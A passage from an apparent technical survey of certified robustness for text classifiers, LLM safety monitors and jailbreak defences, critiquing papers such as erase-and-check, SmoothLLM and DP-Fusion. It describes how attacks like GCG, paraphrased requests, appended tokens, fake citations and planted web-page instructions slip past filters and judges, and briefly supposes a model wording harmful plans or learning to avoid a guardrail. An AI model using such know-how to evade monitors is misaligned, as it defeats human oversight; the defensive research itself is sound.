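| RanMASK (replacements only) | 57.2%, 0.61 | 86.9%, 2.33 | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.9%, 4.83 |
| CERT-ED | 58.6%, 0.75 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 98.2%, 4.94 |
| AdaptDel | 57.0%, 0.99 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.9%, 5.65 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.2%, 0.77 | 88.1%, 2.77 | 96.9%, 12.35 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

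(The published table labels the IMDB rows as SpamAssassin and the SpamAssassin rows as Yelp. A second table in the same paper gives the correct names.)

The spam result is the strongest. An average email has 228 words, and the certificate covers any 12 edits, with accuracy about one percentage point lower. Star ratings depend on finer distinctions, and the method often can't certify them against even one edit. The failure probability was 5% per certificate, much higher than the 0.1% usual for images.

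The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts covered. This is accurate, but it corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly ten million.

Larger certificates didn't mean better resistance to actual attacks. On 200 IMDB reviews, TextFooler, an attack that swaps important words for similar ones, reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5% and CERT-ED's from 88.0% to 53.0%. The attack could change more than the two or three words that a typical IMDB certificate covers.

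### CluCERT and language models behind an API

Masking and deletion work best with a classifier trained on damaged text, but users can't train a commercial model that they can reach only through queries. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tries to certify ChatGPT-3.5 by keeping the damaged texts readable. The model first selects the most important words of the input. CluCERT then makes 1,000 copies, each with some words replaced by synonyms from WordNet and similar sources, groups the copies by meaning, and takes a vote within the largest group. The certificate uses the masking rule with an extra factor γ, so the lead must exceed 2γ(1 − ρ).

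The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 with the same model and word selection. SelfDenoise, which uses a language model to fill in the masked words, reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92.

CluCERT's proof doesn't match its procedure. The masking argument requires each copy to contain no trace of the words it hides. SelfDenoise meets this requirement because the language model receives only the masked text, so filling in the gaps is post-processing. CluCERT instead replaces each hidden word with one of its synonyms. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "careless", the copies that hide "careless" will contain something like "sloppy". The attack then affects every copy, so the probability ρ no longer applies.

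The other steps add to the problem. The factor γ is again RanMASK's approximation, under an explicit assumption of independence. The filter compares copies with the text the system received, so the attacker can influence which votes count. The radius applies to the shortened text, but changing one word in the full text could change whether several others are selected.

CluCERT's radii are therefore better read as a measure of how stable the answers were than as certificates. The method did help against real attacks. On SST-2, with the open model Vicuna, the TextBugger attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against CluCERT, 44.6% against SelfDenoise and 52.3% against RanMASK. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, mainly because it didn't use a language model to fill in the words.

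### Text and image together

Some classifiers take a picture and its caption together as input. A harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can form a hateful meme, and an attacker can alter both. Separate certificates for the picture and the caption don't guarantee the prediction when both are altered, because two small changes together may change the result of a vote that neither would change alone.

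In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to a picture and randomly replace tokens (words or word fragments) in the text paired with it. They then apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to the noisy pairs. The Gaussian noise removes the ties among the probability ratios that usually complicate this calculation for text, which leaves a single equation to solve numerically.

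Differential privacy gives the same bound by composition, because the same optimal test determines the trade-off function of two independent noisy steps. When the text is masked, the bound becomes the formula used earlier for poisoned training sets, where ρ is the share of unaffected votes. Changing one word in a 100-word caption with 10 words left unmasked therefore weakens the guarantee as much as changing 10 records did when the training set was split into 100 parts.

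The main experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels text and images as safe or unsafe, on 400 text-image pairs from the Hateful Memes dataset. In each pair, the text and the image were safe on their own but unsafe together. The attacker could append tokens to the text and alter the image. The results below are averages over the 100 pairs for which at least one method found a useful certificate. Adding noise to the image alone certified a 2-norm radius of 3.99, and adding noise to the text alone certified 3.26 appended tokens. The joint method certified a radius of 3.76 together with one appended token, and up to 3.07 appended tokens.

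These radii depend heavily on an unusual threshold. Instead of a majority vote, the system calls a pair unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are unsafe, about one in 22,000. For a change to the picture alone, the certified radius is

$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right),$$

where p is the share of unsafe copies and τ is the threshold. At σ = 1.0, a pair with half of its copies unsafe gets a radius of 3.91. Under a majority vote its radius would be zero.

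The low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to hide unsafe content, but it also makes false alarms likely. Even if none of 10,000 noisy copies is unsafe, the true share of unsafe copies could be ten times the threshold at the 99% confidence level used, so the system can't confirm that any pair is safe.

Delattre and colleagues also attacked 20 pairs within their certified limits. No attack broke a certificate, but the classifier labeled an average of about 74% of the noisy copies safe, so a majority vote would probably have labeled many of these pairs safe.

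Even with this threshold, the joint guarantees are small. For a picture change of 0.5 and three appended tokens, certified accuracy was 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1.0. With five or more tokens, almost nothing could be certified. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the guarantee covered only 0.33 tokens on average. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per pair on an H100 graphics card, compared with 156 for the picture alone.

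### When the word count misses the meaning

All these distances count words, but users care about meaning, which a few changed words can reverse. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "The film is good" is one substitution, and it changes the correct label from positive to negative. A certificate with a radius of 1 would guarantee that the classifier still labels the review positive, which would be wrong. Small radii on short reviews are therefore partly a sign that the classifier responds correctly to changes in meaning. Spam is different because a 228-word advertisement is usually still an advertisement after any 12 edits.

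Synonym lists are meant to exclude changes that alter a text's meaning, but they do this imperfectly. SAFER lists two words as synonyms if their vectors are similar enough. Words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts and so have similar vectors, which must be corrected to move those words apart. Some listed synonyms still change the meaning in context, as when "polite" replaces "thoughtful" in a review of an airline's response to delays. Zeng and colleagues say that people should judge whether a change preserves the meaning, and that a changed text no longer counts as an adversarial example if people would label it differently from the original. A certifier can't apply this test because people would have to judge trillions of variants.

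A paraphrase poses the opposite problem, because it keeps the meaning but changes most of the words. "The plot drags, but the acting saves it" and "Strong performances rescue a slow story" have no words in common. Masking can't cover this even in principle, because if more than half of the words are different, at least half of the copies will show a changed word, however few words each copy shows. SAFER allows a swap in every position but no change in the order or number of words. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. An attacker can produce a paraphrase with one request to a language model, and none of these certificates would apply to it.

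## Safety classifiers and monitors for language models

A monitor is a model that reads another system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags what is unsafe. Most text monitors are classifiers with two labels, so the certificates for text classifiers apply to them. But operators mostly worry about one kind of error, failing to flag a harmful message, and a certificate that covers only that error can be simpler and sometimes much stronger.

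### A floor under the chance of a flag

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, point out that attackers usually push in one direction. They want spam to pass as ordinary mail, and have no use for the reverse. Only the "sensitive" class then needs a certificate. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, argue the same for chatbots, since few users want a harmless request to look harmful. (The argument is weaker for text from third parties. Someone could plant words in a web page to make a monitor block any assistant that reads it.)

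Suppose a monitor adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the vectors that represent a message's words, and flags a share p of the noisy copies. After any change of size L to the vectors, it still flags at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{L}{\sigma}\right)$$

of them. This is the leader's half of the exact bound for labels. With p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645, so a change of size σ leaves a flag rate of at least Φ(0.645), or 0.74. The rate can't drop below one half until the change reaches 1.64σ.

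The bound also holds for a monitor that gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, with the average score in place of p. Brau and colleagues state the bound as a Lipschitz property. For any model, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same lemma and extends it to noise levels that differ between regions of the input but stay constant within each region.

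An operator can extend the protection by blocking messages at a lower flag rate. With a threshold of 20%, the message with p = 0.95 stays blocked for changes up to 2.49σ. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms. A change of size σ can raise a harmless message's flag rate from 5% to 26%, which is enough to block it.

Pfrommer and colleagues build a network that needs no added noise. Its score for the sensitive class is a convex function of certain features of the input. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the score and its slope at one point give a lower bound on the score everywhere else, without sampling. They tested this on malware and small images, but not on language.

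### Why a radius in embedding space is not a number of words

The 0.74 guarantee applies to vectors, but an attacker changes words. Swapping a word for a near-synonym moves its vector a little, and swapping it for an unrelated word moves it a lot. Suppose the certified radius is 1, near-synonyms are 0.2 apart and unrelated words are 2 apart. The certificate then covers up to 25 near-synonym swaps, because 0.2 × √25 = 1, but it doesn't cover even one swap for an unrelated word.

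Adding more noise doesn't solve this. To keep the floor of 0.74 after one arbitrary word replacement, σ has to be as large as the distance between the two words. At that noise level, the best possible test for telling those two words apart is wrong 31% of the time, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words. Inserting a word is worse because it shifts all the later ones.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions of vectors and sets of sentences the embedding gap. They study classifiers that must recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and check that the label stays constant throughout a region around each sentence's vector. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region correspond to any sentence. Small regions are easy to verify but contain almost no other sentences, and verification gets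 harder as regions grow. Boxes drawn around actual rephrasings contained more sentences and were easier to verify.

A verified region can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. When Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence's vector lies inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

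*Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) considers an attacker who moves the model's input vectors within an energy budget and must keep a warning signal computed from the model's attention below a threshold. The safety measure is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence the attacker can cause between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the change. Rényi differential privacy bounds the same quantity as α falls to 1, except that here the randomness comes from sampling the next word rather than from added noise.

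The paper proves an upper bound, but the bound depends on a Lipschitz constant that is assumed to exist, and the formulas describe a single attention layer. The experiments estimated the measure by running an attack on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, two small models with 12 layers each. A better attack could find a larger divergence, so the results help to compare models but aren't certificates. The results also concern an attacker who can set the vectors directly, which a chatbot's users can't do.

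### Erasing what an attacker may have added

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, counts tokens directly and needs no noise. It protects against an attacker who takes a harmful request and adds up to d tokens to get it past a filter. The method runs the filter on the message as received, then on versions with some tokens erased, and flags the message if the filter flags any version. One of those versions is the original request, so erase-and-check flags the altered message whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

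In privacy terms, this is a one-sided guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 0. If the filter is random and flags the original text with probability p, it flags the attacked text with probability at least p, whereas adding noise always lowers the guaranteed probability below p. Under the bound for random deletion, a filter that uses a majority vote must delete at least 96.6% of the text to withstand 20 inserted words, even if the vote is unanimous.

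The certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, so measuring it requires no attack. It was 92% for a filter built by prompting Llama 2, tested on 520 requests, and 100% for a trained DistilBERT classifier, tested on 120.

More checks mean more chances of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes on different versions of a message were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless messages, but in practice the mistakes are far from independent. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT filter 98%.

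The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 100-token message with up to six added tokens, there are 7 checks if the additions must come at the end, about 600 if they form one block anywhere, and 1.3 billion if they can be scattered. On the much shorter prompts in the experiments, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT, compared with 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 30.

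This is the cleanest guarantee available for a safety filter, but it assumes that the attacker leaves the original request intact and only adds to it. If the attacker replaces even one word of the request, the guarantee no longer holds, because erasing words cannot restore the original one.

### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects the chatbot itself. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A classifier labels whether each answer is a successful jailbreak (an answer the model should have refused to give), and the user gets one of the answers with the majority label.

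The published guarantee assumes that strings produced by automated attacks stop working when a few of their characters change. An attack string is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change. The guarantee is based on how often the random changes will hit at least k of those characters.

SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on an additional assumption, whereas the certificates for images and text assume only a limit on the size of the attacker's change. Without the additional assumption there is no guarantee, because if SmoothLLM changes a tenth of the characters, any single character that the attacker altered remains in nine copies out of ten, and a worst-case bound would have to count all nine as compromised.

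Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the premise on Llama 2 and Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters each, and found that it fails. The attacks' success rate decays gradually as more characters change and levels off above zero. In one of their fitted curves it never drops below about 4%. They replace the premise with a probabilistic one, under which an attack string still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. (This ε is not the privacy parameter.) Each copy of the prompt then defeats the attack with probability at least

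$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ changes land in the attack string}].$$

In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the attack, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, each copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.93. They recommend 10 copies for a 95% chance that the vote is correct, but by their formula three copies would give 98%, and ten would give more than 99.99%.

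The last figure is too optimistic because the experiment measures ε as an average over many attack strings, and the formula applies that average to each string. If 5% of the strings survived every change and the rest survived none, the measured ε would still be 0.05, but voting would stop only 95% of the attacks, however many copies there were.

The new premise is more realistic than the old, but it still describes attacks that somebody has already collected. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the altered copies, but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for strings that survive random changes. They also find that PAIR, an attack that rephrases the request in ordinary language, needs a larger k for the same ε.

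Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) state in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that their certificates cover only random changes, such as typing errors and formatting differences. They found that these changes often shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction, and that subtracting a constant can correct part of the shift. They tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 random variants of each example.

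One of their two bounds adds little. For a model whose output changes by at most γ per unit of distance, and random changes of at most c in each of n input values, it allows the output to move by

$$C+c\,\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln\frac{2m}{\varphi}}$$

across m prompts with failure probability φ, where C is the largest average shift. But if distance means the ordinary 2-norm, such changes can't move the input by more than c√n, so the output can't move by more than cγ√n, even if an attacker chooses them. The other bound uses the output's variance and does exploit randomness. It is loose for large sets, though, allowing 63 standard deviations on top of C for 200 prompts and a 5% failure rate. A guarantee of this kind would be useful to an operator who wants ordinary users with typing errors to get consistent treatment.

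### A masking certificate with the wrong threshold

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim a worst-case guarantee in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They make many copies of the user's message, hide a random part of each from Llama-3-8B, label each response as a refusal or compliance, and take a vote. They also fine-tune the model to handle the missing text. Under the standard rule for this technique, called random masking, altered tokens cannot change the leading label if its lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that a copy hides every altered token.

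The paper's theorem gives the threshold as 1 − 2ρ, but its proof derives 2(1 − ρ), which is higher by exactly 1. The proof then incorrectly concludes that the theorem's inequality follows. The algorithm uses the theorem's threshold.

A simple case shows that the printed rule is wrong. Suppose each copy of a harmful request shows 70% of the tokens, and the model refuses every copy unless the copy shows a certain trigger word. The vote to refuse the original request is unanimous. For one altered token ρ is 0.3, so the printed rule requires a lead of only 0.4 and certifies the refusal. If the attacker replaces one word with the trigger word, the model complies with 70% of the copies and the vote flips.

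The correct rule requires a lead of 1.4 in this case, which is impossible. The next table compares the median radius that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius the correct rule could give. The last column is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Tokens shown | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
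| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% (recommended) | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The method certifies nothing at the recommended setting, and the settings that could certify a few tokens leave the model unable to do much else.

The reported radii are too large even under the paper's incorrect threshold. With 100,000 unanimous runs and a failure probability of 0.1%, the printed rule requires ρ to be above 0.00007. When 70% of the tokens are visible, ρ is at most 0.3 to the power of the radius, which falls below that at a radius of 8. The rule therefore can't certify more than 7 tokens, but the paper reports a median of 8 in one table and an average of 14.6 in another. The proof also covers only replaced tokens, while the main attack in the experiments appends new ones.

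In tests against known attacks, the method cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that appends a string of tokens, from 84.2% to 1.2%. The test results don't depend on the theorem, so the method may well be a useful defence even though it has no certificate.

### Checking a guardrail without noise

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for proofs about guardrail classifiers, another name for safety filters, by examining their last step. Such a classifier turns a message into a vector x and computes a score from the weighted sum w·x + b. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 known toxic texts through three classifiers that they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around the resulting vectors. The lowest weighted sum in a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ is

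$$\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\,w_i u_i)+b,$$

which occurs at a single corner. If the score at that corner is above the flagging threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box.

No box passed, because every configuration contained vectors that the classifier would label harmless. This was true with one box for all the texts and with a separate box for each cluster, at both thresholds.

This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks, because the worst corner combines the worst value of every coordinate. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates that vary independently, each contributes equally to the score, and the box extends three standard deviations each way. The corner's score is then about 83 standard deviations from the average, far from that of any real text.

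Kezins and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the texts themselves. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, so the holes are real. But a box that contains a misclassified text must fail, and running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have found the same mistakes.

Even a certified box would have covered little. In a test with new toxic texts, the single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of them. The method also checks only the last step, so it can't show whether a reworded request would land inside the box.

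They also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the toxic vectors and calculated what share of it each classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives, the shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised the share it would flag to 100%, but then more than a third of the texts it flagged in a separate test were harmless. These figures describe typical toxic text, but an attacker can write atypical text.

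### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on filters that rewrite prompts. Let D be a function that turns each prompt into another before the model reads it, and let f(x) measure how harmful the model's behaviour on prompt x is, with anything below a threshold τ counting as safe. They show that D can't have all of these properties:

- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
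- Utility preservation: D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece). Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. D leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. The score there is 0.5, which is not below the threshold. In a general space, connectedness guarantees that the safe region has such a boundary point.

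This limitation is mild on its own. The filter D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and maps every other prompt to exactly 0.5. It fails only because the output must be strictly below 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues advise operators to set the threshold where borderline behaviour is harmless.

A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only if harmfulness rises steeply enough at the boundary compared with how quickly it changes in the direction D moves prompts. The main test that met this condition with a filter that moved prompts used data from GPT-3.5 Turbo, on a grid with 82 filled cells. The filter, which nobody would deploy, moved prompts almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction of greatest improvement. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and 68 did. Another filter, which could make prompts jump up to eight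 cells, left no unsafe cells, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't continuous.

Smoothing keeps continuity because the noise makes the average score change gradually. It gives up utility preservation because the noise also alters safe prompts. The theorem's version for randomised defences requires every safe prompt's average score to stay exactly the same, and noise generally changes it. A relaxed version allows filters to change safe scores by up to ε, but it proves only that some borderline prompt still scores at least τ − ε. With τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that bound is 0.4, which is a safe score.

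A monitor that blocks messages is discontinuous too, because its decision jumps from "pass" to "block". Bhatt and colleagues list classifiers that reject prompts among the systems their theorem doesn't cover. Real text is also discrete, so a defence that only receives real text doesn't have to behave continuously between one text and another.

The trilemma therefore doesn't rule out certified monitors, but a related limit applies to them. Any path through embedding space from a message that a smoothed monitor blocks to one that it passes contains a point where the flag rate equals the threshold. The certified radius at that point is zero, so certificates can protect only the clear cases.

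### Requests reworded from scratch

Like any other paraphrase, a harmful request that someone rewords from scratch falls outside every worst-case guarantee above.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) trained a DistilBERT monitor on plainly worded prompts to sort messages into 13 kinds of risk and one safe class, then tested it on rewritten prompts that kept the underlying task. Accuracy fell from 78.5% on the plain prompts to 59.1% on the rewrites.

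The paper's own guarantee is statistical. The system gives a set of possible categories for each message, and the guarantee concerns how often that set includes the true category. It held on the rewrites, at a higher cost. The guarantee limits the error rate over a long run of messages but doesn't protect any particular one, so a monitor can meet a 95% target over a month and still miss a critical request.

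### Text with no clean original

A certificate needs an original input to compare with the one the classifier or monitor receives. For a user's prompt, the original is the plain harmful request. When a monitor reads text that a model wrote by itself, there is often no original, because the model can word a harmful plan to escape notice without altering an earlier text.

The operator could still certify the monitor's decision for texts close to the one that arrived, as for images. If the monitor passes a text with a certified radius of three words, it is proven to pass every version that differs by at most three words. The certificate does not show that the text is harmless.

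The difficulty disappears when the danger comes from outside the model. Seferis and colleagues certified the label that a second model gave to LLaVA's responses, measuring changes from the unaltered picture. They treated the whole chain from picture to label as one randomised computation. An operator worried about a planted document could similarly measure changes from the model's input without that document. DP-Fusion, which limits how far certain passages can influence the generated text, also makes this kind of comparison. These comparisons don't help if the model itself is the source of the problem.

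*C-SafeGen* (2026) uses an existing guardrail model to check each claim as the language model generates it, and flags claims above a risk threshold. A calibration step then bounds the risk of the final output for each choice of settings. The method is a form of conformal prediction, whose guarantees are averages and normally require future cases to resemble the calibration data. The bound may therefore not hold for a model that has learned to avoid the guardrail, because its text no longer resembles that data.

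### Many calls for each message

A smoothed monitor has to read each message many times. With the usual failure probability of 0.1%, ten unanimous flags prove only that the true flag rate is above 0.501, which is enough for a majority but leaves almost no certified radius. A hundred unanimous flags prove a rate above 0.933, which guarantees a rate of at least 0.69 after a change of size σ. At a hundred readings per message, a service with a million messages a day would need a hundred million monitor calls a day.

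Published timings can leave out the computation needed for certification. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 runs for their certificates but report 1.95 seconds per prompt. That figure almost certainly excludes those runs, since a single undefended answer took 0.85 seconds.

Kumar and colleagues offer versions of erase-and-check that need less computation but lack the proof. One checks a random 30% of the shortened messages. It caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with up to 20 attack tokens at the end, taking under 0.03 seconds per prompt. It is probably the better choice for most services, as long as nobody describes it as certified.

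Zhou and colleagues add that smoothing depends on how well the original model performs on altered text. If a monitor can't detect a harmful request when half the words are missing, calling it more times won't help.

### Activation probes and model judges

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values while the model runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that developers like probes because they reuse values the model has already computed, and so use far less compute than having a second language model read the text. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a certified probe.

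A monitor could add noise after the language model has run and repeat only the probe, so sampling would take little extra compute. A linear probe doesn't need sampling at all. If its score is w·h + b, where h is the vector of internal values, the smallest change to h that turns a flag into a pass has length exactly (w·h + b)/‖w‖. The remaining obstacle is the embedding gap, because there is no useful bound on how far changing a word in the prompt can move h after dozens of layers of attention.

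Tests of probes are therefore empirical. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines whether a probe's output changes when a model processes the same text under different numerical settings. These differences in settings are accidental, unlike an attacker's changes.

No certified model judge seems to exist either. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on such judges, and no defence was best on robustness, usefulness and cost together. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that changing the prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests whether verdicts stay the same after changes that add no information, such as inserting a random string in the instructions or presenting the same two arguments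 in the opposite order.

Newer models still have this weakness. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), adding fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that generates text, including Anthropic's Claude Opus with extended reasoning. A small judge that doesn't generate text did somewhat better, changing 17% to 25% of its verdicts.

A judge's verdict is a label, so the methods for text classifiers would work on it in principle, but the deletion rates they require are discouraging. To guarantee that a fake 15-word citation could not change even a unanimous verdict, the judge would have to grade an essay from one word in every 22.

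## Limiting how far generated text can move from a safe baseline

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and an operator can limit how far an attacker's text moves those probabilities from a baseline. The baseline might be the same model run without a suspicious document, or a second model trained on different data. If the baseline almost never gives a harmful answer and the deployed system stays close enough to it, the deployed system will rarely give one. This approach can be used for free-form text, whereas voting requires a small set of labels because two runs of a model on the same question rarely produce the same paragraph.

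### Mixing two predictions

DP-Fusion, the method of Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, starts from a prompt in which someone has marked certain tokens as sensitive or untrusted. It then writes its answer one token at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt without the marked tokens. This gives the baseline prediction for the next token.
2. Run it again with the marked tokens included.
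3. Mix the two predictions, with as much weight on the second as a budget allows.
4. Draw a token from the mixture, append it to both prompts, and repeat.

The mixture is λp + (1 − λ)q, where q is the baseline prediction and p is the prediction with the marked tokens. The system uses the largest λ that keeps the order-2 Rényi divergence between the mixture and q within the budget in both directions.

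Suppose a planted document tells the model to write a certain word, and only one other word is possible at that point. The model would write the planted word with probability 0.95 after reading the document and 0.001 without it. With a budget of 0.01, λ is 0.0033 and the planted word's probability is about 0.004. The probability rises to 0.04 with a budget of 1.0 and 0.38 with a budget of 5.0. With a budget of 10, there is no longer any restriction and the probability is the full 0.95.

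DP-Fusion adds no noise, because sampling a token already supplies the randomness that differential privacy needs. The idea comes from PMixED, which James Flemings and colleagues introduced in 2024 to protect training records. PMixED mixes the predictions of several models, each fine-tuned on a separate part of the private data, with those of a public model. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a similar scheme for prompts. Each private record goes into its own prompt, a differentially private mechanism combines the predictions into one token, and every prompt receives that token before the next one is predicted.

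Thareja and colleagues used DP-Fusion to paraphrase 100 documents from the European Court of Human Rights with Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model. Names, dates and other personal details made up 16% of the characters. An attacker who knew the rest of the document tried to pick the missing details from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity measures how well a method predicts the original text, and a score of 1 is perfect.

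| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full document, no protection | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Personal details deleted | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, budget 0.01 per token | 1.459 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, budget 0.10 per token | 1.426 | 29.3% |
| DP-Decoding, most accurate setting | 3.96 | 66.0% |
| DP-Prompt, most accurate setting | 4.26 | 56.7% |

DP-Decoding mixes the model's prediction with a uniform one, and DP-Prompt limits the range of the model's scores. DP-Fusion is far better than either, but only slightly better than deleting the details. Its formal guarantee is also weak, with reported ε from 16 to 66 at δ = 0.001. Even at ε = 16, the factor e^ε is about nine million, so the guarantee doesn't explain the low measured attack success.

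The gap was larger on medical records, where 56% of the characters were private. At a budget of 5.0, the paraphrases scored 0.63 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.50 after deletion, and the attack succeeded about 12% of the time in both cases. But for a 900-token text, a budget of 5.0 corresponds to an ε of about 9,000.

### A planted document

A system that adds web pages to its prompts can mark them as untrusted. To test this, Thareja and colleagues took 100 questions with retrieved passages from the HotPotQA dataset. For each question, they planted each of ten instructions in one of the passages, which made 1,000 cases. The instructions told the model to begin with a phrase such as "I hate humans" or "Hello 3000". They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the phrase word for word.

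The paper's main text reports an attack success rate of 90% or more against the undefended model, but in the appendix only one phrase reached 90%, and the average was 51.2%. With DP-Fusion, no attack succeeded at budgets of 0.001, 0.01 or 1.0. The success rate was 0.2% at 5.0 and 12.8% at 10.

At a budget of 100, the rate was 51.9%, which is 0.7 points above the undefended rate. Thareja and colleagues suspect that mixing weakens the model's safety training, but chance is a simpler explanation. A budget of 100 hardly restricts the mixture, and the difference is well within the sampling error for 1,000 cases.

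No successful attacks in 1,000 cases is a good result, but it is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. The strict criterion also does not count answers that obey a planted instruction using different wording. The test used ten fixed instructions, whereas a real attacker could tune them against the defence.

### What the budget proves

Under composition, the budgets for the individual tokens add up. A text of 100 tokens at 0.01 each has a total divergence D of at most 1 from what the baseline would have written. Mironov gives the bound that turns this into a probability. If the baseline produces some event with probability q, then at order 2 the protected system produces it with probability at most

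$$\sqrt{e^{D}\,q}.$$

The event can be anything that depends only on the text, such as "the answer contains a working exploit". When q is one in a million and the budget is 0.01 per token, the bound on the event's probability is about 0.0016 for 100 tokens and 0.09 for 900 tokens. With a budget of 0.1 per token, 900 tokens give D = 90 and a bound far above 1, which excludes nothing.

The square root makes the bound loose when D is small. Even at D = 0, when the output is identical to the baseline's, it gives 0.001 instead of one in a million. Working out the order-2 divergence for the two outcomes "event" and "no event" gives a sharper limit,

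$$q+\sqrt{(e^{D}-1)\,q\,(1-q)},$$

which equals q at D = 0 and lowers the figure for 100 tokens from 0.0016 to 0.0013.

The operator also has to know q. To show by sampling that an event has a probability below one in a million, with the usual failure probability of 0.1%, the operator needs about 6.9 million runs in which the event never occurs, and the result covers only one prompt.

At a budget of 1.0, the bound for q = one in a million becomes useless after 13 tokens, yet no attack succeeded in the test. A fixed phrase is easy to defend against. Suppose a phrase has four tokens, and the baseline never gives it more than a 10⁻¹² chance, whatever text comes before. Only the budgets of those four tokens count at any one position, so the phrase's chance of appearing there is at most √(e⁴ × 10⁻¹²), or about 0.000007. Its chance of appearing anywhere in 900 tokens is then below 0.7%. This kind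 of argument does not apply to a planted document that slants a long answer slightly at every token.

### When the marked text holds the answer

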